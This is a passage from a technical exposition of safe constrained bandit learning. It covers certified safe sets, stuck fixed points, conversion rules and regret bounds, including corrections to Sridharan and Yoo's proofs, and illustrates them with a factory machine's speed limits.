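This is the expansion step of Berkenkamp and colleagues with ε = 0 and L = 1. So for this class, the reachable safe set with exact knowledge is the same as the smallest fixed point, except for end points like speed 2, which the repeated steps approach but never reach.

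An operator who starts at speed 0 can certify only the speeds from 0 to 2, because the function that equals f* up to speed 2 and x − 2 above it has slope at most 1 and makes every speed above 2 unsafe. An operator who starts at speed 5 can certify the speeds from 4 to 6 but none from 0 to 2. Each interval is a fixed point, and so is their union. The initial safe set therefore determines which fixed point the operator reaches.

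A narrower gap would also stop the operator. If f* touched zero at speed 2 and then fell again, every speed around 2 would be safe, but the operator still could not get past 2. A better slope bound would not help either. For any bound L, the slack at a speed s below 2 is at most L(2 − s), because f* has to climb from its value at s to zero at speed 2. This slack can certify speeds up to 2, but none beyond.

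*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) points out this limitation of SafeOpt for robots, where an action is a setting of the controller. SafeOpt explores only safe settings connected to the one it starts from, so the best setting may lie in a separate region it never enters. The paper notes that separate safe regions occur even in linear systems. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* changes the goal to finding the best setting in the reachable set, because a learner that never tries an unsafe setting cannot in general find the best safe one.

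### When the learner can reach every safe action

If the values of f* on a fixed point Q determine f* everywhere, then Q is the whole true safe set. This is because F(Q) contains only f*, so C(Q), which equals Q, is the set of all actions with f*(a) ≤ 0. Values at d actions in independent directions determine a linear function of d variables. For linear constraints f·a ≤ b, with b > 0, Sridharan and Yoo ensure that the learner can get these values by assuming that every available action of length at most b is safe. If all of these short actions are available, they include actions in every direction.

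The functions in F(Q) only need to all agree on which actions are safe. Suppose the dial in the last example ended at speed 3.5, so that only the speeds from 0 to 2 were safe. Functions that match f* on this interval would still disagree about the values above 2, but the operator would miss no safe speeds, because there are none above 2.

With a more rigid class, a learner can even certify actions across an unsafe gap. Suppose the operator knows that the constraint function is a cubic polynomial, and the true one is

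f*(x) = (x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 6)/50.

The machine's safe speeds on the dial are again 0 to 2 and 4 to 6. Exact values at four speeds determine a cubic, so an operator who knows the exact values from 0 to 2 can work out that 4 to 6 is also safe, without running the machine at the speeds in between.

This requires very precise readings. If a plausible cubic differs from f* by at most ε between speeds 0 and 2, it can differ by as much as 244ε at speed 5. The true value there is −0.06, so to be sure of certifying speed 5, the operator must know f* on the lower interval to within about 0.00025. The operator can therefore cross the gap in principle, but may need more readings than anyone can collect.

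### Freeing a stuck set: another safe action

A learner can leave a stuck set if someone tells it about a safe action outside it. In the three-action example, knowing that action 3 is safe rules out f′ without any readings. On the machine with the resonance, an operator stuck between 0 and 2 could learn from the manufacturer that speed 5 is safe. Readings there would give a slack of 0.5, which certifies the speeds from 4.5 to 5.5. Repeated steps would then extend this set towards 4 and 6.

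Two stuck learners can also make progress by pooling what they know, so the union of two fixed points is not always a fixed point. Suppose F contains f* = (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5), g = (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and h = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). A learner that knows only action 1 to be safe is stuck because it cannot rule out g. A learner that knows only action 2 to be safe is stuck because it cannot rule out h. Together they can rule out both g and h, and so certify action 3.

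### Freeing a stuck set: a smaller class

Removing functions from F can only enlarge C(S), as long as f* remains. In the factory machine example, the dial runs from 0 to 10, the load is θ times the speed, and the true θ is 0.125. Now the operator thinks the load may also jump by some amount ρ, between 0 and 0.3, at all speeds above 6. In fact there is no jump, and speeds up to 8 are safe.

The operator can learn θ from the initial speeds 0 to 5 and certify speeds up to 6, where the load is 0.75 of the limit. Just above speed 6, the load could jump to 1.05 of the limit. No reading at or below speed 6 gives any information about ρ, so the operator cannot certify any higher speed. If the manufacturer guarantees that the extra load is at most 0.2, this does not determine ρ, but it lets the operator certify speeds up to 6.4. From readings between 6 and 6.4, the operator then learns that ρ is zero,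 and the certified set grows to the full range from 0 to 8.

The operator cannot check the guarantee from inside the stuck set. The functions that the guarantee excludes match f* on the whole set, so no reading there could distinguish them from f*. If the guarantee were wrong and the true jump were 0.3, all readings up to speed 6 would be unchanged, and at speed 6.4 the load would be 10% over the limit.

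### Freeing a stuck set: readings from outside it

Another solution is to get information about actions outside the safe set without the risk of playing them. In the factory, the operator could test a spare bearing on a bench at speed 7.

A change of context can have the same effect. Suppose the whole load, including any jump, is proportional to the weight of the material, and one day the material weighs 0.8 times as much as usual. Even with ρ = 0.3, the load stays within the limit up to speed 7.6. The operator can safely run above speed 6 that day, learn that there is no jump, and use speeds up to 8 on normal days afterwards. Sridharan and Yoo define P* only for problems without contexts. With contexts, the same definition applies to pairs of an action and a context, and the light day provides safe pairs that do not exist on normal days.

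GoSafe gets readings from outside the set by interrupting trials. A robot controller with bad settings usually takes some time to bring the robot into danger. SafeOpt makes no use of this time, because it treats a setting as a single choice that is either safe or unsafe. Baumann and colleagues monitor the robot's state during the trial and switch to a safe backup controller if necessary. Their algorithm has three stages:

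1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state until it can neither expand the safe set nor find a better candidate for the best setting.
2. It varies the starting state along with the controller settings, again using only pairs it has certified. This shows from which states which backup controllers can keep the robot safe. It may also reveal a path between safe regions that are separate when the starting state is fixed.
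3. It tries settings from anywhere, including uncertified ones, but only from starting states in the safe set. If the robot comes to the edge of the states from which a backup is known to work, the backup takes over.

When the third stage finds a new safe region, the algorithm returns to the first two stages to explore it. The second stage must come before the third because the algorithm would have to interrupt many trials if it knew only a few backup states. Under assumptions about the robot's dynamics, Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe converges to the best safe setting overall while avoiding failures with high probability. They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, which swings from a rotating arm.

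The third stage supplies values of the constraint at actions outside the fixed point of the operator C, which the original protocol never allows. This works only if there is time to step in. A bearing that fails the moment its load exceeds the limit leaves no time, so the machine's operator would need the bench test or the light day instead.

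## Which function classes let the learner keep its losses low

Choosing speeds from the certified set protects the bearing, but for a long time the set may not contain the best safe speed. To keep its regret low, the learner needs certified actions that perform well now and help it enlarge the set. In Sridharan and Yoo's method, an ordinary online learner proposes an action from the possible set O_t, which always contains the best safe action. A conversion rule M then replaces the proposal with an action from the certified set P_t. The regret depends on how much loss the replacement adds and how much the learner finds out about the constraint by playing it.

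### Proposing an action

In each round the online learner receives O_t and returns a probability distribution p̃_t over the actions in O_t, from which it draws a proposal ã_t. Sridharan and Yoo assume a number Reg_OL such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total expected loss of the proposals is at most Reg_OL more than the total loss of the best action that was in every O_t.

The assumption allows an adversary to choose a different safe set each round. The harm to the learner is limited because the rival action has to be in all of the sets, so the learner could have proposed it in any round. Sridharan and Yoo prove that some algorithm achieves a Reg_OL of at most twice the sequential Rademacher complexity, though their proof does not construct the algorithm. This complexity measures how closely the losses of the actions can follow a sequence of random signs. For N actions and losses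 between 0 and 1, it is at most √(2T ln N). With 100 actions and a million rounds, Reg_OL is then at most about 6,100, or 0.006 per round.

One algorithm for linear losses runs gradient descent on the convex hull of O_t, the smallest convex set that contains O_t. The resulting point may lie outside O_t, but it is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points in O_t, where d is the number of dimensions. The algorithm draws one of these points with probabilities equal to the weights. Because the losses are linear, the expected loss of the draw equals the loss at the average point.

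### The price of a conversion

Sridharan and Yoo measure the quality of a conversion by

V_κ = max_y { E[ℓ(a, x_t, y)] − E[ℓ(ã, x_t, y)] } − κ·E[Δ_t(a, x_t)],

where ã follows the proposed distribution p̃_t and a follows the distribution that M makes of it. The first part is the extra loss from the conversion under the worst possible outcome y. The second part is κ times the expected width at the action the learner plays. Since the width limits how much a reading there can reveal, κ acts as an exchange rate between loss and information.

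After 400 days, the plausible factors θ for the small machine run from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose the loss at speed a is 1 − a/3 and the online learner proposes 2.5, the edge of the possible set. The rule converts this to 1.67, the edge of the certified set. This adds 0.28 to the loss, and the width at speed 1.67 is 0.33. With κ = 1, V_κ is about −0.06, so the information fully offsets the added loss. With κ = 0.5, V_κ is about 0.11, so the information offsets only part of it.

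For a given κ, the best rule chooses the distribution over P_t that minimizes V_κ. One can find it by solving a two-player game over a fine grid of actions, but Sridharan and Yoo call this method inefficient and give simpler rules for particular classes. In the example, the best rule for any κ also plays 1.67, since a higher certified speed has a lower loss and a larger width.

The best rule also needs a value for κ, and the learner cannot know the ideal one in advance. In the preprint, a bandit algorithm tries the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to √T and learns which performs best. This adds a term of order √(T log T) to the regret. The 2025 version instead starts each round with κ = √T and halves κ as long as V_κ stays negative. The resulting value is at most twice the smallest κ that would work in every round.

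### From the conversion price to a regret bound

Theorem 4.3 of Sridharan and Yoo turns these pieces into a bound on the regret. The proof takes five steps.

1. While the oracle's error bound holds, every action that is always safe belongs to every O_t. Replacing the best always-safe action with the best action common to all the O_t can only make the rival stronger.
2. The proposals lose at most Reg_OL more than this rival.
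3. The learner's actual losses differ from their expected values because it draws its actions at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, this adds at most √(2T ln(1/δ)).
4. What remains is the extra expected loss from the conversions. By the definition of V_κ, the extra loss in round t is at most V_κ plus κ times the expected width at the action played.
5. The summed-width bound limits the total of these widths to αT + 20·Reg·E(F0, α)/α for any α > 0.

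Altogether, for every κ > 0,

Regret_T ≤ Σ_t V_κ(t) + κ·(αT + 20·Reg·E(F0, α)/α) + Reg_OL + √(2T ln(1/δ)).

The proof relies on three events: the error bound of the regression, the guarantee for the proposals, and the bound on the random draws. Each fails with probability at most δ, so all three hold together with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

The bound is useful if a moderate κ makes V_κ at most 0 in every round, because the first sum then disappears. The smallest such κ is the largest possible ratio of extra loss to width,

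κ* = sup ( E[ℓ(a, x, y)] − E[ℓ(ã, x, y)] ) / E[Δ(a, x)].

The preprint takes this supremum only over proposals in the certified set, apparently by mistake. Certified proposals need no conversion, so the ratio would be 0 under a rule that leaves them unchanged, and the theorem would then imply that conversion never adds loss. Large losses come from converting proposals that are possible but not certified. The 2025 version corrects the definition by taking the supremum over the possible set. The learner therefore needs Reg, the eluder dimension and κ* to be small. Linear functions keep all three small.

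### Linear constraints: scaling the proposal back

Suppose the constraint is θ·a ≤ b, with a known b > 0 and an unknown vector θ. All available actions of length at most b are safe from the start, so θ has length at most 1 if these actions cover every direction. No action is longer than D_a, and moving an action by a distance r changes its loss by at most D_ℓ·r.

Sridharan and Yoo's conversion rule multiplies the proposal ã by the largest factor γ between 0 and 1 for which γã is certified. The set of available actions must be convex and contain 0, so that every scaled action is available. The rule itself doesn't use κ.

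Let w be the width at ã. The following argument shows that γ cannot be very small and then bounds the ratio in κ*.

1. Since ã is in the possible set, some plausible vector θ₁ satisfies θ₁·ã ≤ b.
2. Every plausible θ differs from θ₁ by at most w at ã, so θ·ã ≤ b + w.
3. Multiplying by b/(b + w) gives at most b for every plausible θ. The action scaled by this factor is therefore certified, and γ ≥ b/(b + w).
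4. The scaling moves the action by at most (1 − γ)·D_a, so the loss rises by at most D_ℓ·D_a·(1 − γ).
5. The width at γã is γw, because the functions are linear. The ratio of extra loss to width is at most D_ℓ·D_a·(1/γ − 1)/w, and by step 3 this is at most D_ℓ·D_a/b.

So κ* ≤ D_ℓ·D_a/b. For the small machine with θ between 0.4 and 0.6, the rule gives the following speeds.

| Proposal ã | Width at ã | Speed guaranteed by step 3 | Speed played |
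|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The guarantee is exact at 2.5, the edge of the possible set, and too cautious elsewhere.

For linear functions, Reg and the eluder dimension are both of order d up to logarithms, and Reg_OL is at most 4·D_ℓ·D_a·√(T ln(2/δ)). With D_ℓ and D_a fixed, Sridharan and Yoo obtain a regret of order

(d/b)·√T·log(T/(dδ)).

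The constants are large. In the small machine, D_ℓ = 1/3, D_a = 3 and b = 1, so κ* is at most 1. With Reg = 4, an eluder dimension of 14 and δ = 0.01, the theorem limits the regret over a million days to about 79,000, of which 67,000 comes from the widths. But if the oracle's predictions match the true θ and the operator always runs at the edge of the certified set, the regret is about 2,700.

### Why learning during the work beats learning first

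Chaudhary and Kalathil achieved a regret of order T^(2/3) when the constraints are linear and an adversary chooses the losses. Their learner first explores for a fixed number of rounds and only then starts choosing good actions.

Suppose the operator of the small machine also spends n days at speed 1 to learn θ, then runs at the fastest certified speed without further updates. Each exploration day adds 1/3 to the regret. After n readings, the error in θ is 2/√n, which adds about 8/(3√n) to the regret on each later day. Over a million days, about 25,000 days of exploration minimizes the total regret, which is then also about 25,000. An operator who runs at the certified edge from the first day has a regret of 2,700, roughly one-ninth as much.

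The scaling rule avoids a separate exploration phase. It shortens a proposal but keeps its direction, so the reading improves the estimate in that direction. Directions that no proposal uses may remain uncertain, but this does not raise the regret.

### A small initial set is expensive

The regret bound has b in its denominator. When the width at a proposal is 0.5, the rule keeps at least two thirds of the proposal if b is 1, but may keep only a sixth if b is 0.1.

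Short actions also give the learner less information about θ. Halving an action's length halves the difference between the values of two candidate vectors at that action, while the noise stays the same. If the learner can play only actions of length b, halving b means it needs four times as many readings to estimate θ equally well.

The shape of the initial set matters less. Suppose the learner knows only that actions are safe if the absolute values of their coordinates add up to at most b. This set is smaller than the ball of radius b, so it leaves a larger class F0. According to Sridharan and Yoo, this increases the eluder dimension by a factor of log d.

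### Finite sets of actions

With finitely many actions, scaling may not be possible. Sridharan and Yoo instead assume the separation condition from the discussion of stuck sets, under which some certified action has width at least Δ₀ as long as some possible action is uncertified. Under their rule, the learner plays the certified action with the largest width until the certified set equals the possible set, then plays the proposals unchanged.

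The preprint appears to contain a second slip here, because its rule lets the learner pick the action with the largest width from the whole set A. In the version of the three-action example where f′ is −0.4 at action 2, the widths before any readings are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The printed rule would therefore start with action 2, which is unsafe under the plausible function f″. The 2025 version restricts the choice to certified actions.

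That version also changes the bound on κ* from 1/Δ₀ to 2/Δ₀. The 1/Δ₀ bound still holds, because losses lie between 0 and 1, so a conversion can add at most 1. For either bound, the supremum in κ* should cover only sets of functions that contain f*, because the separation condition applies only to those sets. This restriction is harmless as long as f* remains plausible.

The learner does not need to know Δ₀ to follow the rule, and for long runs the counting lemma gives a better regret bound than κ* does. Every exploring round has a width of at least Δ₀ at the action played, so the number of such rounds is at most

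(16·Reg/Δ₀² + 1)·E(F0, Δ₀/2).

Each of these rounds adds at most 1 to the conversion loss, and the other rounds add nothing. In the three-action example, with Reg = 1, Δ₀ = 0.2 and an eluder dimension of at most 3, there are at most 1,203 such rounds. If the predictions are exact, there are 52, with 26 at each of actions 1 and 2. The bound through κ* would allow a conversion loss of about 77,000 over a million rounds, because it counts width in every round, even after exploration has ended.

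### Curved constraints and several constraints

A generalized linear constraint has the form σ(θ·a − b) ≤ 0, where σ is a known increasing curve with σ(0) = 0. Sridharan and Yoo show in the 2025 version that if the slope of σ is at least c > 0, applying σ to every function in a class with bounded κ* gives a new class whose κ* is at most the old one divided by c.

The curve does not change the sign of any constraint value, so the certified and possible sets stay the same for any given set of parameters, and the same conversion adds the same loss. Only the widths change, and they shrink by at most a factor of c. For linear functions this gives κ* ≤ D_ℓ·D_a/(bc). The newer argument removes a factor from the preprint's bound, the ratio of the steepest slope to the shallowest.

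If the curve is nearly flat in places, with a slope of 0.05, the bound on κ* is 20 times as large. This happens when a sensor responds weakly to load. The operator gives up as much production for each reading as before, but the reading separates the candidates less clearly.

With m linear constraints, the learner scales the proposal down until it satisfies all of them. In the earlier example where the motor can also overheat, the width at a proposal of 2.5 is 0.5 for the bearing and 1 for the motor. The larger width implies a scaling factor of at least 1/2, and so a speed of at least 1.25, which is below the certified limit of 1.43.

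If we define the width at an action as the largest width among the m constraints, the bound D_ℓ·D_a/b stays the same for any m. But the eluder dimension in Sridharan and Yoo's analysis becomes m times as large, so their regret bound grows to order (md/b)·√T, up to logarithmic factors.

### Monotone constraints

Many physical limits are monotone, meaning that a higher speed never reduces the load. The safe speeds then form a single interval, so the operator cannot miss a separate safe region. But monotonicity alone does not let the operator certify any higher speed. If F contains all non-decreasing functions, one of them equals f* up to the highest certified speed and jumps above the limit just after it.

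Bounds on the slope are enough to fix this. Suppose the operator knows that the slope of the constraint function is always between c and L, with c > 0. Let e be the highest certified speed. The conversion rule plays e whenever the proposal is higher, and otherwise leaves the proposal unchanged. A short calculation bounds κ* for this rule:

1. A proposal ã above e is possible, so some plausible function is at most 0 at ã. Its slope is at least c, so its value at e is at most −c(ã − e).
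2. Since the operator cannot certify any speed above e, and no plausible function can jump, the largest plausible value at e is 0.
3. The width at e is therefore at least c(ã − e), while the conversion adds at most D_ℓ(ã − e) to the loss. Hence κ* ≤ D_ℓ/c.

With D_ℓ = 1/3 and c = 0.25, κ* is at most 4/3. Unlike in the linear case, the bound does not depend on the size of the initial set. If c were zero, the load could level off exactly at the limit. The operator would then be unable to tell from readings at e whether higher speeds are safe, and could be stuck.

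This class is difficult because it is large. In a sequence that counts towards the eluder dimension at accuracy ε, a piece of the dial of length ε/(2L) can contribute at most four speeds. The dimension is therefore of order L/ε for a dial of fixed length, compared with log(1/ε) for a linear function. The best possible Reg is also larger, of order T^(1/3), and the theorem gives a regret of order T^(7/9). The average regret still goes to zero, but much more slowly than for linear constraints. If the operator knows that the load also follows a formula with a few parameters, the linear or generalized linear rates may apply.

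### The same idea for convex losses

Hutchinson and colleagues independently developed the scaling idea for linear constraints and proved a regret bound of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The losses can be any convex functions with bounded slope. The learner knows that the action 0 is safe and that the constraint vector has length at most S, so it can start with a safe ball of radius b/S.

The random draw from the convex hull does not work for curved losses, because the average loss of several points can exceed the loss at their average. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore need an online algorithm for non-convex sets. One option is a continuous version of Hedge, which gives each action a weight and lowers the weights of actions with high losses.

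The algorithm keeps the two sets fixed for a whole phase. A phase ends when the determinant of the matrix V, which records the past actions, doubles. By then the learner has collected substantial new information, so it recomputes both sets and restarts the online algorithm. There are only about d log T phases, so the restarts add little to the learner's total loss.

To save computation, Hutchinson and colleagues also offer a version that needs only 2d projections onto convex sets per round, but its regret bound is of order d^(3/2)·√T. In 100 dimensions, this is about ten times the first version's bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

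They also study a different problem, in which each round has a new random linear constraint. The learner satisfies the constraint on average over the randomness in every round, with regret still of order √T, but may violate it in individual rounds. The learner must also know an action that satisfies the average constraint with room to spare, and the constraint's average value at that action.

### Sharp corners in the safe set

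A safety margin excludes more of some safe sets than of others. *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* measures this effect by what it calls sharpness. For a set D and a margin Δ, the shrunk set D_Δ contains the points of D that remain in D when one moves them by up to Δ in any direction. The sharpness is the greatest distance from a point of D to the nearest point of D_Δ:

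Sharp_D(Δ) = max over x in D of min over y in D_Δ of ‖x − y‖.

When two straight edges in the plane meet at an angle φ, the nearest point of the shrunk set is Δ/sin(φ/2) from the corner. This distance is 1.4Δ for a right angle and 5.8Δ for 20 degrees. If the best safe action is in the narrow corner, the same uncertainty adds about four times as much to the learner's loss as it would in the right-angled one.

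For every bounded convex set with a non-empty interior, the sharpness is at most a constant times Δ. For polytopes (sets with flat sides), the constant depends on how close to parallel the sides meeting at a corner are. Some non-convex sets also satisfy such a bound, but a set that narrows to a cusp does not. For the region between the curves y = x² and y = −x² near zero, the sharpness is of order √Δ, so a margin of 0.0001 excludes a tip of length about 0.01.

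The learner in that paper first explores at random for T′ rounds. It then picks the certified action that would be best if the unknown parameters were as favourable as the data allow. Its regret bound contains the terms T′ and T·Sharp(Δ), with a margin Δ of order 1/√T′. When the sharpness is proportional to Δ, the best T′ is of order T^(2/3), and so is the regret. For the cusp, the same calculation gives T^(4/5). If the safe set has a spur with no width, no shrunk set has points near the tip, and the bound grows in proportion to T.

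To choose T′, the learner must know a lower bound on the largest margin that keeps the shrunk set non-empty. In simulations with three polytopes in three dimensions, the regret after the exploration phase depended on the polytope's sharpness.

A similar scaling argument bounds sharpness. If a convex set contains a ball of radius b around 0, scaling any of its points by 1 − Δ/b brings that point into the shrunk set. The point moves by at most D_a·Δ/b, so the sharpness is at most D_a·Δ/b. The factor D_a/b also appears in the bound on κ*. The rates differ because sharpness uses the same margin in every direction, so the learner benefits only once it knows all directions well. Sridharan and Yoo's bound counts uncertainty only at the actions the learner plays.

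### Avoiding the eluder dimension, and constraints that drift

The eluder dimension makes the theorem uninformative for general neural networks. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) removes it from the regret bound for a related problem, in which the learner sees only the outcomes of the actions it selects. The paper uses offline regression, which fits a function to a batch of past data instead of making a prediction in each round. The result needs an additional condition on the rewards when there are infinitely many actions.

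The safety guarantee in that work applies to the expected cost of each randomized decision. On the small machine, a learner could choose speed 1 or speed 3 with equal probability. The average load would equal the bearing's limit, but on half of the days the load would be 1.5 times that limit. The result therefore does not replace Sridharan and Yoo's theorem when every action must stay within the limit.

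*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) relaxes a different assumption by letting the constraint change slowly instead of staying fixed. It proves zero violation and sublinear regret against a sequence of comparison actions. The algorithm gives the constraint a weight and adjusts that weight in every round. It uses one step size in safe phases and another in danger phases, and it identifies the phase from the sign of the gradient it computes for the weight.

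## Why a stuck safe set can rule out good performance

On the machine with two safe intervals, an operator who starts at speed 0 can never certify a speed above 2. This does no harm if speed 2 fills all the orders. But if there are enough orders to keep the machine busy at speed 6, the operator loses the same amount of production every day, so regret grows in proportion to the number of days.

Sridharan and Yoo turn this observation into an impossibility result, Proposition 4.6 of their preprint. In Lemma 4.5 and Theorem 4.7, they argue that a learner faces such a trap whenever the conversion price V_κ stays positive on average. In the 2025 version, these results are Proposition B.6, Lemma B.5 and Theorem 4.4, with nearly the same proofs. Two steps in the proofs need correcting.

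### Three premises and a bound

Proposition 4.6 concerns a problem with no contexts, where each action a has the same loss ℓ(a) in every round. It assumes a set P* with three properties: P* is safe, knowing f* exactly on P* certifies no action outside P*, and every action in P* has a loss at least c* higher than that of the best safe action, where c* > 0.

The conclusion is that any learner that stays safe in every round with high probability has Regret_T ≥ c*T.

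Because P* is safe, one can give the learner all of P* as its initial safe set, which only adds to what it knows. Sridharan and Yoo conclude from the second property that the learner must then stay in P* forever. By the third property, its loss in every round is at least c* more than that of the best safe action.

Suppose the loss at speed a on the machine with two safe intervals is 1 − a/6. The best safe speed is 6, with a loss of 0, while the best speed in the lower interval, between 0 and 2, has a loss of 2/3. An operator who stays in the lower interval has a regret of at least 600 after 900 days.

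### From a persistent conversion price to a stuck set

V_κ is the loss added by converting a proposal into a certified action, minus κ times the width at the action played. Theorem 4.7 states that if the average of V_κ over the rounds has a positive limit for some κ, whichever conversion rule the learner uses, then no safe learner can achieve sublinear regret. Lemma 4.5 is meant to supply the set P* that Proposition 4.6 needs.

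The theorem assumes that there are no contexts, the loss function never changes, and the noise is standard normal. It also assumes that the eluder dimension is finite at every accuracy, and that both the regression error bound and the online learner's regret grow more slowly than T. Finally, it assumes that every unsafe action has the same loss as the best safe one. On the small machine, this last condition holds if the day's orders are always exactly what the machine can produce at speed 2, since running faster then gains nothing.

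Without the condition on unsafe actions, V_κ could stay positive even if the learner already played the best safe action. The learner might never be able to rule out an unsafe action with a very low loss, so that action would remain in the possible set forever. The online learner would keep proposing it, and every conversion would add loss.

The argument for the lemma has four steps:

1. The average loss of the proposals approaches the lowest loss of any action. By the condition on unsafe actions, this is the loss of the best safe action.
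2. Widths are never negative. If V_κ averages at least c*, conversion therefore adds at least c* to the loss on average.
3. Suppose the learner ever certified an action with a loss less than c* above the best. It could then play that action in all later rounds, and the average of V_κ would fall below c*. So the learner never certifies such an action.
4. Now let P* be the union of the certified sets of the learner described earlier, which always plays the certified action with the largest width. By step 3, all actions in P* are at least c* worse than the best safe one, and Sridharan and Yoo argue that P* cannot be enlarged.

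The average only needs to stay positive for a single κ, because the average width at the actions played goes to zero. Subtracting κ times that width therefore makes no difference in the limit. For the same reason, the theorem does not distinguish a problem with κ* = 1 from one with κ* = 1,000. A learner can achieve sublinear regret in both, although the regret bounds may differ by a factor of a thousand.

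The condition must hold for every conversion rule, because a poor rule can make an easy problem look impossible. Suppose the operator of the small machine always leaves the dial at speed 0 and so learns nothing about θ. If speed 2 would exactly fill the orders, even the best conversion on any given day is to speed 1, which adds 0.5 to the loss and has width 1. For κ = 0.1, V_κ is then 0.4 every day, although an operator who ran the machine at speed 1 would soon certify higher speeds. The preprint includes the words "any M" in the lemma, and the 2025 version omits them, though its proof still relies on them.

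### A learner that guesses

The proof of Proposition 4.6 does not account for the small risk δ that the guarantee allows. The following example, which is not in either version of the paper, shows that a learner that chooses at random can sometimes use this risk to escape a stuck safe set.

Suppose a machine has 101 settings, and the operator knows that one of them is safe. Under f*, all 101 are safe. For each of the other 100 settings, F also contains a function that makes that setting unsafe and equals f* everywhere else. The loss is 0.5 at the known safe setting and 0 at the others.

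The known setting alone forms a set P* with all three properties, and c* is 0.5, so according to Proposition 4.6, every safe learner has a regret of at least 0.5T. But suppose the operator draws one of the 100 settings at random before the first round and keeps it throughout. If f* is the true function, the drawn setting is safe. If one of the other functions is true, there is a 1% chance that the operator has drawn the unsafe setting. The operator therefore meets a 95% guarantee whichever function is true, and has no regret.

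The example also contradicts Theorem 4.7. All the functions agree at the known setting, so the width there is zero and V_κ is 0.5 in every round, for every κ and every conversion rule. The theorem's other assumptions also hold.

The operator has not certified anything here. The gamble is acceptable only because each candidate function makes just one setting unsafe, so a random choice will probably avoid it.

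A stricter guarantee limits this kind of escape. By the earlier argument about stuck sets, each action outside P* has probability at most δ of being the learner's first outside action. With N outside actions, the learner leaves P* with probability at most Nδ. In the example with δ = 0.001, this limit is 10%, which the operator can reach by drawing each of the 100 settings with probability 0.001 and otherwise staying in P*. The corrected form of Proposition 4.6 is that the learner stays in P* with probability at least 1 − Nδ, in which case its regret is at least c*T.

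With infinitely many actions, this bound gives no information, and a learner may escape however small δ is. For example, suppose the outside settings are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and f* equals −1/n at setting n. Suppose also that, for each n, F contains a function that equals f* everywhere except at setting n, where it equals +1/n. At accuracy ε, only settings with n < 2/ε can count towards the eluder dimension, so the dimension is finite at every accuracy. A learner that picks one of the first 1,000 settings at random has a risk of at most 0.1%. For a smaller δ, it can pick from a longer list.

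The bound on the learner's probability of leaving P* depends on how many functions it takes to make every action outside P* unsafe. Suppose k functions match f* on P*, and every outside action is unsafe under at least one of them. Then whichever outside action the learner tries first violates the constraint under at least one of the k functions, so the learner's risks under these functions add up to at least its probability of leaving P*. Each risk is at most δ, so the probability of leaving is at most kδ, even with infinitely many actions.

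On the machine with two safe intervals, k is 1 because a single function, equal to f* up to speed 2 and to x − 2 above that speed, makes every higher speed unsafe. An operator with δ = 0.01 therefore stays between 0 and 2 with a probability of at least 99%.

A similar argument applies to Sridharan and Yoo's own example, where the constraint is f·a ≤ 0 and the learner knows only that a = 0 is safe. If f is a uniformly random vector of length 1, any given non-zero action is unsafe with probability 1/2. A learner that leaves 0 with probability q therefore has an average risk of q/2 over f, so q can be at most 2δ. In both examples, random guessing helps little, and the impossibility result holds almost as stated.

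### Actions exactly on the boundary

Step 4 of the argument for Lemma 4.5 can fail even when F, unlike in the earlier two-action example, contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its functions. Suppose there are again two actions, and the candidate functions are

f(1) = θ − 1/2 and f(2) = θ, with θ between −1/2 and 1/2.

Action 1 is safe for every θ, and action 2 is safe only if θ ≤ 0. The true θ is 0, so action 2 is safe but exactly at the limit. The loss is 0.5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2.

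If Reg is 1 and the oracle's predictions are exactly right, the plausible values of θ range from −0.01 to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds at action 1, and from −0.001 to 0.001 after a million. Some positive values always remain, so the learner never certifies action 2. Errors in the predictions shift this range, but it still contains some positive values unless the total squared error reaches Reg.

The union of the certified sets is therefore {1}. But someone who knew f* exactly at action 1 could infer that θ is 0 and certify action 2, so {1} lacks the second property. Adding action 2 gives a set that contains the best safe action and so lacks the third property. No set containing action 1 has all three properties, yet the average of V_κ tends to 0.5, so the lemma as stated is false.

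The proof goes wrong when it passes to the limit. It relies on the claim that an action must have been certified in some round if it is safe under every function that remains plausible in all rounds. In the example, only θ = 0 remains plausible in all rounds, but in any single round some positive values are plausible too.

The learner is still stuck because it can barely distinguish the true θ = 0 from a tiny positive value η, under which action 2 is unsafe. Pinsker's inequality, from information theory, shows that with standard normal noise, the probability of any event after T readings at action 1 differs between the two cases by at most η√T/2. For a million rounds and η = 0.000001, the difference is at most 0.0005.

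A learner that meets its guarantee when θ = η tries action 2 in these rounds with probability at most δ. When θ = 0, that probability is therefore at most δ + 0.0005. The added term approaches zero as η shrinks, and η can be arbitrarily small, so the learner leaves action 1 with probability at most δ when θ = 0. Its regret is then 0.5T with probability at least 1 − δ.

A weaker version of the second property is enough for this argument. For every outside action and every ε > 0, F must contain a function that stays within ε of f* on all of P* and makes that action unsafe. With finitely many actions, the set constructed in step 4 has this weaker property. Once the certified set stops growing, every uncertified action is still unsafe under some plausible function, and that function differs from f* on P* by at most the width, which goes to zero. Theorem 4.7 therefore holds for finite action sets,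 with the small correction that when there are N outside actions, a safe learner has regret of at least c*T with probability at least 1 − Nδ.

### Nearly stuck sets in a finite run

Theorem 4.7 concerns the limit as the number of rounds grows, so it does not apply to a learner that is stuck for a very long time but not forever. Suppose that in the three-action example f′ equals −0.201 at action 2 instead of −0.2. With Reg = 1 and exact predictions, the learner certifies action 3 after 1,000,001 rounds at action 2. This delay has no effect on average regret in the limit.

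Over 10,000 rounds, the learner does almost as badly as if it were stuck forever. With standard normal noise and 10,000 readings at action 2, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.001 · 100/2 = 0.05 between f* and f′. So a learner that is safe under f′ tries action 3 with probability at most δ + 0.05 when f* is true. This bound holds for every method, including those that do not use plausible sets. If action 3 is much better than the other two, regret grows linearly over these rounds with probability at least 0.95 − δ.

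### When some violations are acceptable

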